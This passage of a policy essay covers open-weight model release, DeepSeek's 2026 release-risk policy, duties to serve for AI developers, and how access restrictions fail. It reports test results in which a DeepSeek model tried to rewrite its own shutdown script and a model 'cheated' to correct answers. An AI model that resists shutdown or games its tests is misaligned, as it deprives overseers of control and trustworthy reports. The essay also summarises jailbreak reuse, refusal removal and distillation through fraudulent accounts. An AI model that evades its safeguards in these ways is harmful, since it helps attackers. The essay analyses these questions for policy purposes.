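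OpenAI made a similar comparison before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as a well-equipped attacker might. It still performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its High threshold. It was at most slightly more capable in biology than existing open models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

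Marginal risk can be misleading over many successive releases. Suppose criminals can find ten useful flaws a year with existing tools, and a regulator allows any release that adds no more than five. Five successive models that each add four would all pass, but the criminals could then find thirty a year. A careless release by one developer also makes the next dangerous model appear to add little risk. A regulator could avoid this by adding an absolute limit, or by measuring every release against the tools available on a fixed date.

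Kapoor and colleagues applied their method to earlier studies of misuse and found that those studies could not establish how much risk open models added in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Supporters of openness conclude that governments shouldn't restrict publication on such weak evidence. Özcan and colleagues disagree, arguing that the absence of a catastrophe so far doesn't show that more capable models will be safe, and that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake. How much proof a developer needs before publishing depends partly on whether anyone can correct the decision later.

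### Why mistakes last

Seger and colleagues argue for caution in releasing model weights because nobody can take them back once they are published. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* cites Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that was found after its release to be capable of producing child sexual abuse material. Its distributor eventually withdrew the model, but copies still circulate widely.

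Developers also can't reliably repair a published model. When maintainers update ordinary software to fix a flaw, most users want to install the update. A developer can publish safer weights too, but a criminal will prefer the old ones. Seger and colleagues add that attackers can study an open model to find tricks that also work on closed models.

Delaying release can also do permanent harm, so irreversibility doesn't decide every case. Criminals may exploit a flaw that a volunteer with an open model would have found and reported. The danger from an old model can also shrink as maintainers fix the flaws it can find. The argument from irreversibility is strongest where defences improve slowly and a single attack could be catastrophic, which is truer of biological weapons than of most software flaws. Someone can therefore consistently support publishing a model good at programming and oppose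 publishing one that could help make a biological weapon.

Seger and colleagues think developers can provide many of the benefits of openness in other ways, such as by giving researchers special access, releasing models in stages and letting outsiders take part in decisions. These alternatives could give researchers much of what open weights offer them. They do less for a hospital that wants to keep its records private or a country that fears losing access, because the developer still runs the model.

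### Which safeguards survive

Open release would be safer if developers could build in protections that users can't remove. Filters on the developer's servers don't protect downloaded models. In November 2026, the safety organisation Concordia AI published tests of a DeepSeek model with and without such filters. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of tests with the provider's filters active and 40% without them. DeepSeek had commissioned Concordia to evaluate its V4-Pro model, according to 程's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026).

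A model released with open weights keeps its trained refusals, but people can get round them. The research organisation FAR.AI found in *Security Stress Test* that a jailbreak prompt shared on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model also worked unchanged on DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Someone with little skill can reuse the same prompt for many harmful requests.

Further training can remove refusals altogether. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while adapting it, and standard tests often missed the change. Researchers have therefore tried to develop safeguards that withstand further training. Qi, Wei and colleagues examined leading methods in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) and found that small changes to an attack could defeat protections that had seemed durable.

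Removing dangerous material from the training data has worked better than adding safeguards after training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, far more than models with safeguards added later, and showed no detectable loss of other abilities. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in a request.

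Those models were small by frontier standards, and a determined attacker could train for longer. Filtering training data also works better against some dangers than others. A developer can leave out specialised texts on biological threats and still train a useful general model, but it would be much harder to leave out the knowledge needed to find software flaws, because a model learns much of it from ordinary code.

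### Gated downloads and Meta's changing practice

Since no safeguard is sure to survive release, some researchers want to limit who can download the most capable models. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* proposes stricter conditions for more advanced models, and some of these models might be available only to verified users. An article in Just Security also recommends basing the form of release on each model's risk, but expresses doubt that anyone can keep public information from selected groups.

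In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers and considered each application separately. Within about two weeks, someone had posted the files where anyone could download them. This kind of gating therefore works best with very few recipients. A developer could also require researchers to use the weights on secure computers that prevent copying, but that would amount to structured access.

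Meta later dropped this approach. In July 2023 it published Llama 2 under a licence that allowed research and commercial use. A year later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open models would be good for developers, Meta and the world. The licence was hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models although the terms prohibited it.

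In 2025 Meta published the weights of its Llama 4 models without publishing an assessment of them against its own safety framework. The framework didn't commit Meta to publish one. That July, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it opened. Companies that build on open models face the risk that a developer will stop releasing them, even if it has published all its models so far, because it has no duty to continue.

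### Delayed release

A developer can also run a model as a hosted service before publishing the weights. During the delay, the developer can correct faults that customers discover, and software maintainers can use the model to find and fix flaws in their code. In August 2025, Elon Musk announced that his company xAI had published the weights of Grok 2.5, its best model of the previous year.

A fixed delay is easy to plan around, but a model doesn't become safe on a particular date. A developer could instead wait for a condition, such as fixes reaching most users of the affected software, though outsiders would find that harder to check than a date.

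### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

DeepSeek has set out in writing when it would withhold model weights. АиФ, citing Russian-language accounts, reports that the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in July 2026 that DeepSeek would open even its most powerful models. On 3 December, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its systemic risk policy, which made that promise conditional. The company said it remained committed to open weights, and Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) notes that DeepSeek did not announce that it was closing any particular model.

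The policy covers four areas of risk:

- large-scale cyberattacks
- chemical and biological weapons, including whether a model makes them easier to design, obtain or use
- harmful manipulation, such as deceiving large numbers of people or influencing important decision-makers
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model.

According to a Beijing News report by 赵 (2026), *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, DeepSeek asks in each area what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the available protections can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The answers can differ between the hosted service and the downloadable model, so each needs its own approval. Before publishing weights, DeepSeek tests the model again with its service filters switched off, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without them.

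DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and leading closed models. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company assigns a separate level in each risk area and doesn't use an overall ranking.

| Level | The model's ability in a risk area | Rule on publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Allowed after the standard assessment |
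| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below leading closed models | Requires further risk analysis, protective measures and approval by an ethics committee; DeepSeek also considers a phased release |
| L3 | Equal to or above leading closed models | Forbidden unless the analysis shows a sufficient, documented safety margin; also requires the committee's approval |

Suppose DeepSeek trains a model that is weaker than its closed rivals overall but matches the best of them at finding software flaws. The model would be L3 for cyberattacks even if it were L1 in the other three areas. DeepSeek might keep the weights private but offer the model on its website with filters against misuse. Inc. Russia reports that the company could also delay publication, release a different version or limit some of the model's abilities.

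L1 works much like a marginal-risk test, since a model weaker than one already available should add little danger. It also has the weakness of such tests, because if another company publishes a more dangerous open model, DeepSeek's next model could fall from L2 to L1 without being any safer. DeepSeek could then skip the extra analysis.

DeepSeek also checks L2 and L3 models against red lines, or levels of danger that it considers unacceptable. These limits don't change with the competition. They come from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网). Whether a model crosses a red line depends on where someone would use it, who poses the threat and what the model would enable them to do. These assessments are based largely on expert judgement rather than fixed numbers, so two careful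 reviewers could disagree about whether a model has crossed a line.

DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that they come from the company's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and that DeepSeek may invite outside experts. ChinaTechNews adds that the teams that test a model must be independent of those that manage its release. This should make it harder for a product manager to influence the tests, but DeepSeek still makes the final decision, and it benefits from publishing popular models.

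DeepSeek plans to state in each model's public documentation which risks it evaluated and why it published the model, which would be a clear improvement. In September 2025, the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* reported that the company had run internal evaluations without publishing the results. Three months later, Transformer found that the documentation for DeepSeek's V3.2 model didn't mention safety tests. Even under this plan, ChinaTechNews reports, DeepSeek doesn't promise to publish its full safety-margin analysis for its most capable models, so outsiders couldn't check the most important release decisions.

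The status of the policy is also uncertain. Guancha noticed on 4 December that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website.

### Other Chinese developers

Alibaba and Tencent reduced the offensive cyber abilities of some advanced models before releasing them, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno in *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. The reduction protects the public even after the models are downloaded, provided that further training can't easily restore the lost abilities. But it may make the models less useful to defenders, who often need to show that an attack works before they can fix the flaw.

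Few Chinese developers publish enough evidence to judge such measures. According to Actualno, an October 2026 analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety test results for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. Many of those models may have been too weak to need extensive testing, so the figure doesn't show how many dangerous models went untested.

Chinese officials have meanwhile paid more attention to the risks. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes growing concern about the abuse of open models in a non-binding safety framework from China's most influential AI standards body. A new version of the framework in September 2026 warned that the most powerful models could get around their protections and resist being shut down.

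The Chinese government could stop companies from publishing weights. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that officials did not consider the risk of release unacceptable when DeepSeek published V4 and Moonshot AI published Kimi K3. Open releases also give China influence, because companies around the world build Chinese models into their work. In the United States, the Trump administration has floated a ban on Chinese open-weight models, but KrASIA's *Why open-weight AI is the new frontier in the US-China tech race* reports that large and small American technology companies oppose such restrictions.

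If DeepSeek withholds a model, Inc. Russia expects customers who need to run AI on their own computers to turn to open models from Alibaba, Moonshot AI and others. Criminals could do the same. Withholding the model would therefore keep a dangerous capability from being openly available only as long as those competitors lacked an equally capable model or also chose not to release one.

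## Duties to serve, as for utilities and platforms

When a developer keeps a model's weights private, customers depend on the developer for access. A duty to serve would protect them by treating the model somewhat like a railway or telephone line, which the owner must offer to the public on fair terms. The duty would apply to models already on sale and is meant to stop the developer from refusing customers for bad reasons, such as rivalry or dislike.

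### Common carriage, separation and essential facilities

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) divide the AI industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. They argue that a few large companies control the technologies that applications depend on, and that some of these companies also sell applications. A developer that sells access to its model may therefore compete with its own customers. It could charge them more than it charges its own product teams, give its own products a better version of the model first, or deny a rival access. It could also copy a customer's successful idea, which would discourage people from investing in new applications.

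Narechania and Sitaraman prefer rules set in advance to antitrust lawsuits filed after the damage is done. One such rule is common carriage, which requires a business to accept all customers on equal terms. According to AEI's *Should Platforms Be Treated as Common Carriers*, a carrier usually needs just cause to discriminate. Carriers traditionally had to publish their prices and charge everyone the same. Without a rule on prices, a company could accept a rival as a customer and then charge more than the rival could pay. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest that similar rules could apply to large general-purpose models and their programming interfaces.

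Another rule, structural separation, forbids the owner of a network to compete with the businesses that depend on it. With one exception, the US Hepburn Act of 1906 barred railroads from carrying goods from companies in which they had a stake, so they had no shipments of their own to favour. Separation is easier to enforce than equal treatment, because a regulator only has to check which businesses a company owns. To enforce equal treatment, it has to monitor prices and service, or rely on complaints from customers who may fear retaliation. But a separated company can still overcharge or reject customers, so Narechania and Sitaraman recommend combining the two rules.

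They see the strongest case for separation in cloud computing, and Jayapal's proposed charter would similarly split AI infrastructure from AI systems. The concern is that AI companies may rely on a competitor for some of their computing power. SpaceX, for example, owns the AI developer xAI and rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, which compete with it. Curry (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Turns to Reflection AI in $6.3B Compute Deal*, reports that SpaceX agreed to supply another competitor, Reflection AI, for $150 million a month.

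The essential-facilities doctrine is a narrower rule from antitrust law. In 1912 the US Supreme Court ordered a group of railroads that controlled the bridges and terminals at St Louis to admit rivals on fair terms. In 1983 a federal appeals court considered AT&T's refusal to connect MCI, a competing long-distance company, to its local telephone networks. It required MCI to show four things:

- A monopolist controls the facility.
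- A competitor can't reasonably build its own.
- The monopolist has refused to let the competitor use it.
- Sharing is feasible.

The doctrine has since lost ground in the United States, where the Supreme Court said in 2004 that it had never recognised the doctrine. Most AI customers would also struggle to meet the first two conditions, because a company that OpenAI turns away can buy from Anthropic or Google, or download an open model. Sitaraman acknowledges in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* that DeepSeek matched or beat American companies' AI with a fraction of their resources, which makes it harder to call any one model irreplaceable.

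The doctrine would fit better when a developer has a capability that nobody else offers, as Anthropic claimed of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. But such a lead may not last as long as an antitrust case, which can take years.

European law is more favourable to customers. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on Google's refusal to make an electric-car charging app work with Android Auto, its system for car displays. The court held that a dominant company that has opened its platform to outside developers may have to admit another app even if the app could survive without the platform. The company may still refuse if admitting the app would compromise the platform's security.

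### Cursor and Windsurf

Cursor is a programming tool that lets users choose among models from several developers. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's maker on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) announced that OpenAI would stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November and would not provide future ones, including Astra. OpenAI's contract gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of control.

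OpenAI said it could not trust SpaceX to follow its terms because other companies owned by Elon Musk had broken them. It accused Twitter of breaching a contract after Musk bought the company, and cited Musk's sworn admission that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. According to Benzinga, xAI had used distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, to help build its chatbot Grok.

*OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), by the analyst firm IDC, argues that the withdrawal turned access into a competitive tool and strengthened Codex, OpenAI's own coding product. OpenAI may have had a real grievance and also wanted to weaken a competitor. Outsiders could not establish how much each motive contributed.

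The cut-off never took effect. OpenAI extended the deadline in November, then announced a new agreement on 2 December that also covered Astra. By then SpaceX had renamed the tool Grok Build. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement includes stronger protections on the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs, but neither company disclosed the financial terms. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that OpenAI did not explain its change of mind or describe the protections. Other customers therefore can't tell what would lead OpenAI to cut them off, or what they could offer to prevent it.

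OpenAI's decision to cut off Cursor would have done limited harm to individual programmers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*, notes that they could have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor by opening their own accounts and paying standard prices. OpenAI's refusal to deal applied only to Cursor as a company.

Anthropic had made a similar decision a year earlier. In June 2025 it cut most of the direct access that Windsurf, another coding tool, had to its Claude models, with less than a week's notice. News outlets had reported that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI and that Anthropic was short of computing capacity. OpenAI's purchase fell through, Cognition bought Windsurf in July, and Anthropic restored access.

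Anthropic's main complaint about Windsurf was who might buy it, whereas OpenAI at least accused Cursor's new owner of past misconduct. In both cases, a small company had built a product on a model whose developer sold a competing product, and a change of ownership put its access to that model at risk.

### Exclusions by country and account bans

OpenAI and Anthropic publish lists of the countries they serve, and China is on neither. In September 2025 Anthropic also excluded companies anywhere that are more than 50% owned by companies from regions it does not serve. It argued that governments such as China's can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore can therefore lose access even if nobody has accused it of misuse.

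Restrictions on foreign ownership also have a long history in regulated industries. Sitaraman's *Deplatforming* notes that the United States long denied broadcasting licences to foreigners, partly to keep foreign propaganda off its networks. There the government decided which foreigners to exclude, whereas Anthropic set its ownership rule itself. A duty to serve could limit such exclusions to those required by law. Governments would then be accountable for these exclusions, but Anthropic could no longer act on a security risk before a government did.

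Individual users can lose access when a developer suspects them of misuse. OpenAI and Anthropic let banned users appeal, but each company decides the appeals itself. The EU's Digital Services Act gives users of social networks and similar platforms stronger rights. The platform must give reasons for a ban and handle complaints. Users can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, although that body's decision isn't binding. Legislators wrote these rules for services that publish users' posts, so they fit private chatbot conversations poorly.

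In an 1897 case that Sitaraman describes, the US Postmaster General had stopped all mail to a man accused of running an illegal lottery. A federal court in Kentucky held that the Post Office could refuse fraudulent mail, but couldn't cut the man off from the postal system without due process. A similar rule could usefully limit bans by AI developers. A developer could block a dangerous request immediately, but would have to meet a higher standard of proof before closing the account. That protection matters more as people come to rely on one account for their work.

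### What happened to earlier platforms

Facebook opened its platform to outside developers in 2007 and let their apps collect data about users and users' friends. It later restricted this access for competitive reasons and to protect users. In 2013, with Mark Zuckerberg's approval, it stopped Vine, a video app owned by Twitter, from helping users find their Facebook friends. In 2014 it announced that apps would lose access to most data about friends. That change had a strong justification, because one app had gathered data on up to 87 million people, and the data reached the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. A duty to keep access open on the old terms would have protected Vine, but it would also have left users' data exposed.

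American antitrust law gave developers little help. In 2021 a federal judge ruled that Facebook's general policy of refusing competitors access to its interface was lawful. Facebook could also buy a rival instead of excluding it, and the advocacy group Public Knowledge argues that it neutralised one by buying Instagram when users were moving to mobile phones.

Twitter depended heavily on outside developers in its early years, and some built popular apps for reading and writing posts. In 2012 it limited how many users new apps of this kind could have without its permission. In January 2023, under Musk's ownership, it banned all such apps. It then ended most free access to its data, which many researchers had relied on. A company has good reasons to welcome outside developers while it is trying to grow, but those reasons can disappear once it has enough users or a new owner.

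App stores are a closer comparison to AI models, because their owners are expected to screen what they distribute. Apple checks iPhone apps for fraud and malicious software, but it also sells apps that compete with the ones it reviews. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires dominant app stores to publish fair and non-discriminatory conditions of access and offer a way to settle disputes. Apple must also allow competing app stores on iPhones, though it may take necessary and proportionate measures to protect the phone. The Act therefore allows a company with a duty to admit others to screen for danger.

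Apple's conduct in the United States shows how a company can undermine such a duty. In 2021 a federal judge ordered it to let apps direct customers to outside payment systems. Apple allowed this but charged a commission of up to 27% on those purchases, which left developers little reason to use the outside systems. In 2025 the judge found that Apple had violated the order.

The EU has also taken some decisions about access away from platforms. Under the Digital Services Act, researchers studying the risks of a very large platform can apply to a national regulator for the platform's internal data. The regulator vets them, and the platform must then provide the data or explain why doing so would endanger security or confidential information. The European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. A similar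 system could let safety researchers study closed models without the developer's approval.

### Whether a duty to serve allows dangerous requests to be refused

The usual objection to a duty to serve is that a telephone company carries calls without judging them, whereas governments and the public expect AI developers to refuse dangerous requests. Public Knowledge says that common carriers must carry all lawful traffic, but argues that social media platforms shouldn't have to. AI developers are even less like common carriers, because their models compose answers rather than carry other people's words. Developers therefore bear more responsibility for harmful answers than a telephone company does for harmful calls.

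Common carriers never had to accept everyone. Sitaraman shows that American law has long balanced their duty to serve against reasonable grounds for exclusion, and many of those grounds have equivalents in AI.

| Ground for refusal | Earlier example | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| No capacity | An innkeeper whose rooms were full | A developer without enough chips to serve more customers |
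| Harm to other users | A caller in Iowa who kept disrupting a shared telephone line after a warning | A customer who attacks or overloads the service |
| Illegal use | A Western Union customer who sent racing information to illegal bookmakers | A customer who uses a model to break into computers |
| Past misconduct | A known thief who wanted to board a steamboat | A customer who previously copied a model through its answers |

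These exceptions had limits. The Iowa telephone company won its case in 1909 partly because it had set reasonable rules and warned the caller. In 1945 a New York court held that a telephone company couldn't refuse service on mere suspicion of illegal use. Sitaraman finds that carriers had terms of service as early as the nineteenth century, and that these terms did not cancel their duty to serve. Under such a duty, an AI developer could therefore keep its usage policy but couldn't write it so broadly that it could refuse anyone.

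The rule against acting on suspicion is harder to apply to AI. A telephone company could usually wait for evidence of a crime, because one call seldom causes a catastrophe, but an AI developer can't wait for proof that a customer is building a biological weapon. The developer can avoid much of this problem by refusing certain requests from everyone. If no customer can get instructions for making a nerve agent, the developer doesn't have to guess who would misuse them. It would still break its duty to serve if it refused a newspaper's custom because the newspaper had criticised it.

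This solution fails for capabilities that the developer gives only to vetted users, such as writing exploits. Here the duty could guarantee each applicant a fair decision, but not access. The developer would publish its criteria, apply them equally to competitors and give reasons for refusing. An outside reviewer could overturn a decision that didn't follow the criteria. Anthropic already publishes conditions for its cybersecurity programme, so the main change would be to replace its sole discretion with this review. It could show its methods for detecting misuse only to the reviewer. In an emergency it could suspend a customer and justify the suspension afterwards.

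Such a system would probably have treated the two coding tools differently. Anthropic could not have cut off Windsurf merely because a competitor planned to buy it. It could have cited a capacity shortage, but only if it rationed access by a rule that also applied to other customers. OpenAI had a stronger case against Cursor, since xAI's violation was more than suspected. The reviewer would still have had to decide whether xAI's conduct justified excluding another company with the same owner, and whether a narrower restriction would have been enough, as the December agreement suggests it would have been.

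A duty to serve could also make developers too permissive. If a developer risks a penalty for every wrongful refusal but seldom pays for the harm a customer causes, it will accept customers it has doubts about. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by protecting good-faith refusals, but the broader the protection, the more easily a company can present a commercial decision as a safety measure. A developer can also discriminate without refusing anyone, for example by giving a competitor slower answers. Separating model development from the sale of products built on models would remove much of the motive, but it would also stop developers from designing a model and a coding tool together, even though doing so may produce better tools.

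American developers might also challenge the duty as a restriction on free speech. *Why Social Media Platforms are not Common Carriers* (Bhagwat, 2022) discusses a Florida law that called for treating social media platforms much like common carriers. In 2024 the Supreme Court indicated that the First Amendment protects a platform's choice of which posts to show in its main feed. An AI company could make a similar argument about its model's answers. A law that only restricts which customers the company may refuse would be easier to defend than one that dictates what the model must say.

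A developer might benefit from losing some of its discretion over whom it serves. According to the policy blog Wetmachine, nobody demands that mobile companies stop serving white supremacists, because people accept that these companies must serve everyone. Companies that can choose their customers face campaigns to drop unpopular ones. A duty to serve would give an AI developer a legal reason to resist such pressure, including from politicians who want it to cut off a critic.

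## How well access restrictions hold and how long they help

Restricting access to a closed model shuts out some honest users as well as criminals. The restriction is justified only if it gives others enough time to prepare by keeping a dangerous capability from people who would misuse it. The restriction fails if those people get the capability out of the closed model anyway, or if another developer publishes an equally capable model. Most of the evidence comes from cybersecurity, so it supports only weak conclusions about biological weapons or other dangers.

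### Getting past safeguards

GPT-6 Astra had a 91.5% refusal rate in OpenAI's tests, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses one version of a request will often refuse the next. Still, a refusal rate alone is weak evidence of how well a model withstands repeated attempts. On a hosted service, attackers who keep trying may lose their account.

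Nobody monitors attempts to get around a downloaded model's safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute met little resistance when it tested several open models for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times. The security company Irregular gave 13 attack scenarios to GLM-5.3, which refused none and completed three, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Users can also download "abliterated" models, from which someone has already removed the refusals. Many are available on Hugging Face, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*.

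Safeguards on closed models are stronger, but they have not prevented serious crimes. In autumn 2025 Anthropic reported what Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) calls the first large-scale cyber espionage campaign conducted almost entirely by AI. ThreatCluster's *AI-Driven Cyber Threats Escalate* describes a hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to compromise at least 14 companies, although he hid his tracks so badly that he revealed personal information. Both models were closed, so although ThreatCluster presents the case as a warning about open-weight models, it is better evidence that ordinary safeguards on a public service don't always stop even a careless criminal.

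Attackers use open tools too. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that researchers at the company Dream found that an automated attack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents.

These cases don't show how often safeguards fail, because developers can report only the misuse they detect, and attackers who give up after a few refusals seldom tell anyone. Disagreement about how well safeguards work can also have political consequences. Such a dispute preceded the US government's order of June 2026.

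Failures become more harmful as models improve. In December 2026 AISI reported tests on a simulated company network with strong defences. With their safeguards switched off, GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network's research section in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median cost of $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra. The result shows that someone who gets past Astra's safeguards gains much more than someone who gets past Sol's. It doesn't show that the models could take over a well-guarded company, because the network had no security staff to respond and a configuration error gave the models an easier start than AISI intended.

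### Fraudulent accounts and stolen weights

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to get around its exclusion of Chinese customers. It said all three used Claude's answers to train their own models, a practice called distillation. It attributed more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax.

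The developers bought access from services that resell it through large networks of accounts. When Anthropic banned one account, the reseller replaced it with another. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers to make the copying harder to detect. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

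Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, payment patterns and other data about the requests. It says some of this data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Its post describes the data but doesn't reproduce it, so readers can't check the attribution. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. According to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar complaint to a committee of the House of Representatives, saying that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. Anthropic and OpenAI both compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic used its disclosure to argue for export controls on chips.

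Anthropic also claims that the Chinese developers' rapid progress depends in significant part on copying, which is harder to establish than the existence of the accounts. The three companies Anthropic named do not include Z.ai, which made the open models that did best in the cyber tests by AISI and the research organisation Epoch AI. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, the simplest explanation for Z.ai's results is that the company is very good at its work.

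Copying might instead explain why some open models are good at one task and poor at another. In July 2026 the British and American testing institutes found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models at building exploits. The Decoder suggests distillation, which means training on another model's answers, as a possible reason. Closed models often refuse to write exploits, so a developer copying them would get few such answers to train on. If this is right, filters that block dangerous requests also make the blocked skills harder to copy.

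The fraudulent accounts gave access to a public service. Entering a vetted programme with thousands of false identities would be much harder, but criminals can take over a genuine member's account. If a programme has 200 organisations, as Anthropic's did by June, and each has a 1% chance per year of losing control of an account, there is an 87% chance that at least one will do so within a year. Admitting more defenders therefore increases the risk, although the developer can close a stolen account once it notices the theft.

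A developer can't take back stolen weights. The leaks of Stable Diffusion and Meta's first LLaMA model showed how quickly a file can spread. Theft of a restricted model would also leave defenders worse off than an announced release would, because they might not know that attackers had it.

### The open-weight lag

Even a restriction that nobody gets around loses much of its value when an open-weight model with the same capability appears. The time until that happens is the open-weight lag. Its length depends on which capability researchers test and what they count as a match.

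Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of general capability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model then available and looked for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The two dates were four months apart on average. This test is lenient because an open model counts as caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of recalculations with resampled benchmark scores. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the average gap grew to six months. By this rule, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, had overtaken GPT-5 from August 2025 but not Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025.

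Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers focus more on the public ones. The index also leaves out closed models with too few public results, and developers sometimes keep their best models unreleased. Restricted models are therefore among the most likely to be missing.

AISI measured cyber skills directly, using 70 short tasks and several longer attacks on simulated networks. The short tasks ranged from those suited to a technically trained beginner to those requiring an expert with at least ten years of experience. One of the longer attacks had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. On the 32-step attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI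 therefore put the lag at four to seven months.

| Tester and date | Ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months on average since January 2023 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
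| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

The last two figures come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. AISI and Epoch used different tests, so the two cybersecurity figures don't show that the lag grew between July and October.

AISI warns against applying its result to other capabilities. It also says the result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jump in cyber skills that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. An average lag can be misleading after such a jump, because followers may need longer to match an exceptional model than an ordinary one.

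Epoch's October figure suggests that this happened. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reports that GLM-5.3, then the top open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, scored where closed models had been six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 was announced in August, so the comparable closed models date from January or February, before Mythos Preview. On that reading, open models had still not matched Mythos Preview six months after Anthropic announced it.

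This counts against *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026), which argued in June that open models had closed the gap. At about the same time, CAISI, the US testing institute, found that GLM-5.2 was significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models. The gap looked smaller in a November test by the company Vals, where an open DeepSeek model completed 73% of tasks on simulated networks, against 81% for OpenAI's most advanced trusted-access cyber model (The Geek, *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*). Open models may be close behind in carrying out multi-step attacks but much further behind in building new exploits.

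OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month that Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's full attack simulations. From then on, keeping similar abilities from criminals depended on OpenAI's safeguards as well as Anthropic's choice of partners.

### A worked example of the defenders' interval

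The lag helps defenders only if they use it. Suppose a developer gives defenders a restricted model on 7 April, the date of Anthropic's Glasswing announcement, and open models match it four to seven months later, between 7 August and 7 November. The defenders' margin is:

time left = open-weight lag − time to find flaws − time to fix them − time to install the fixes

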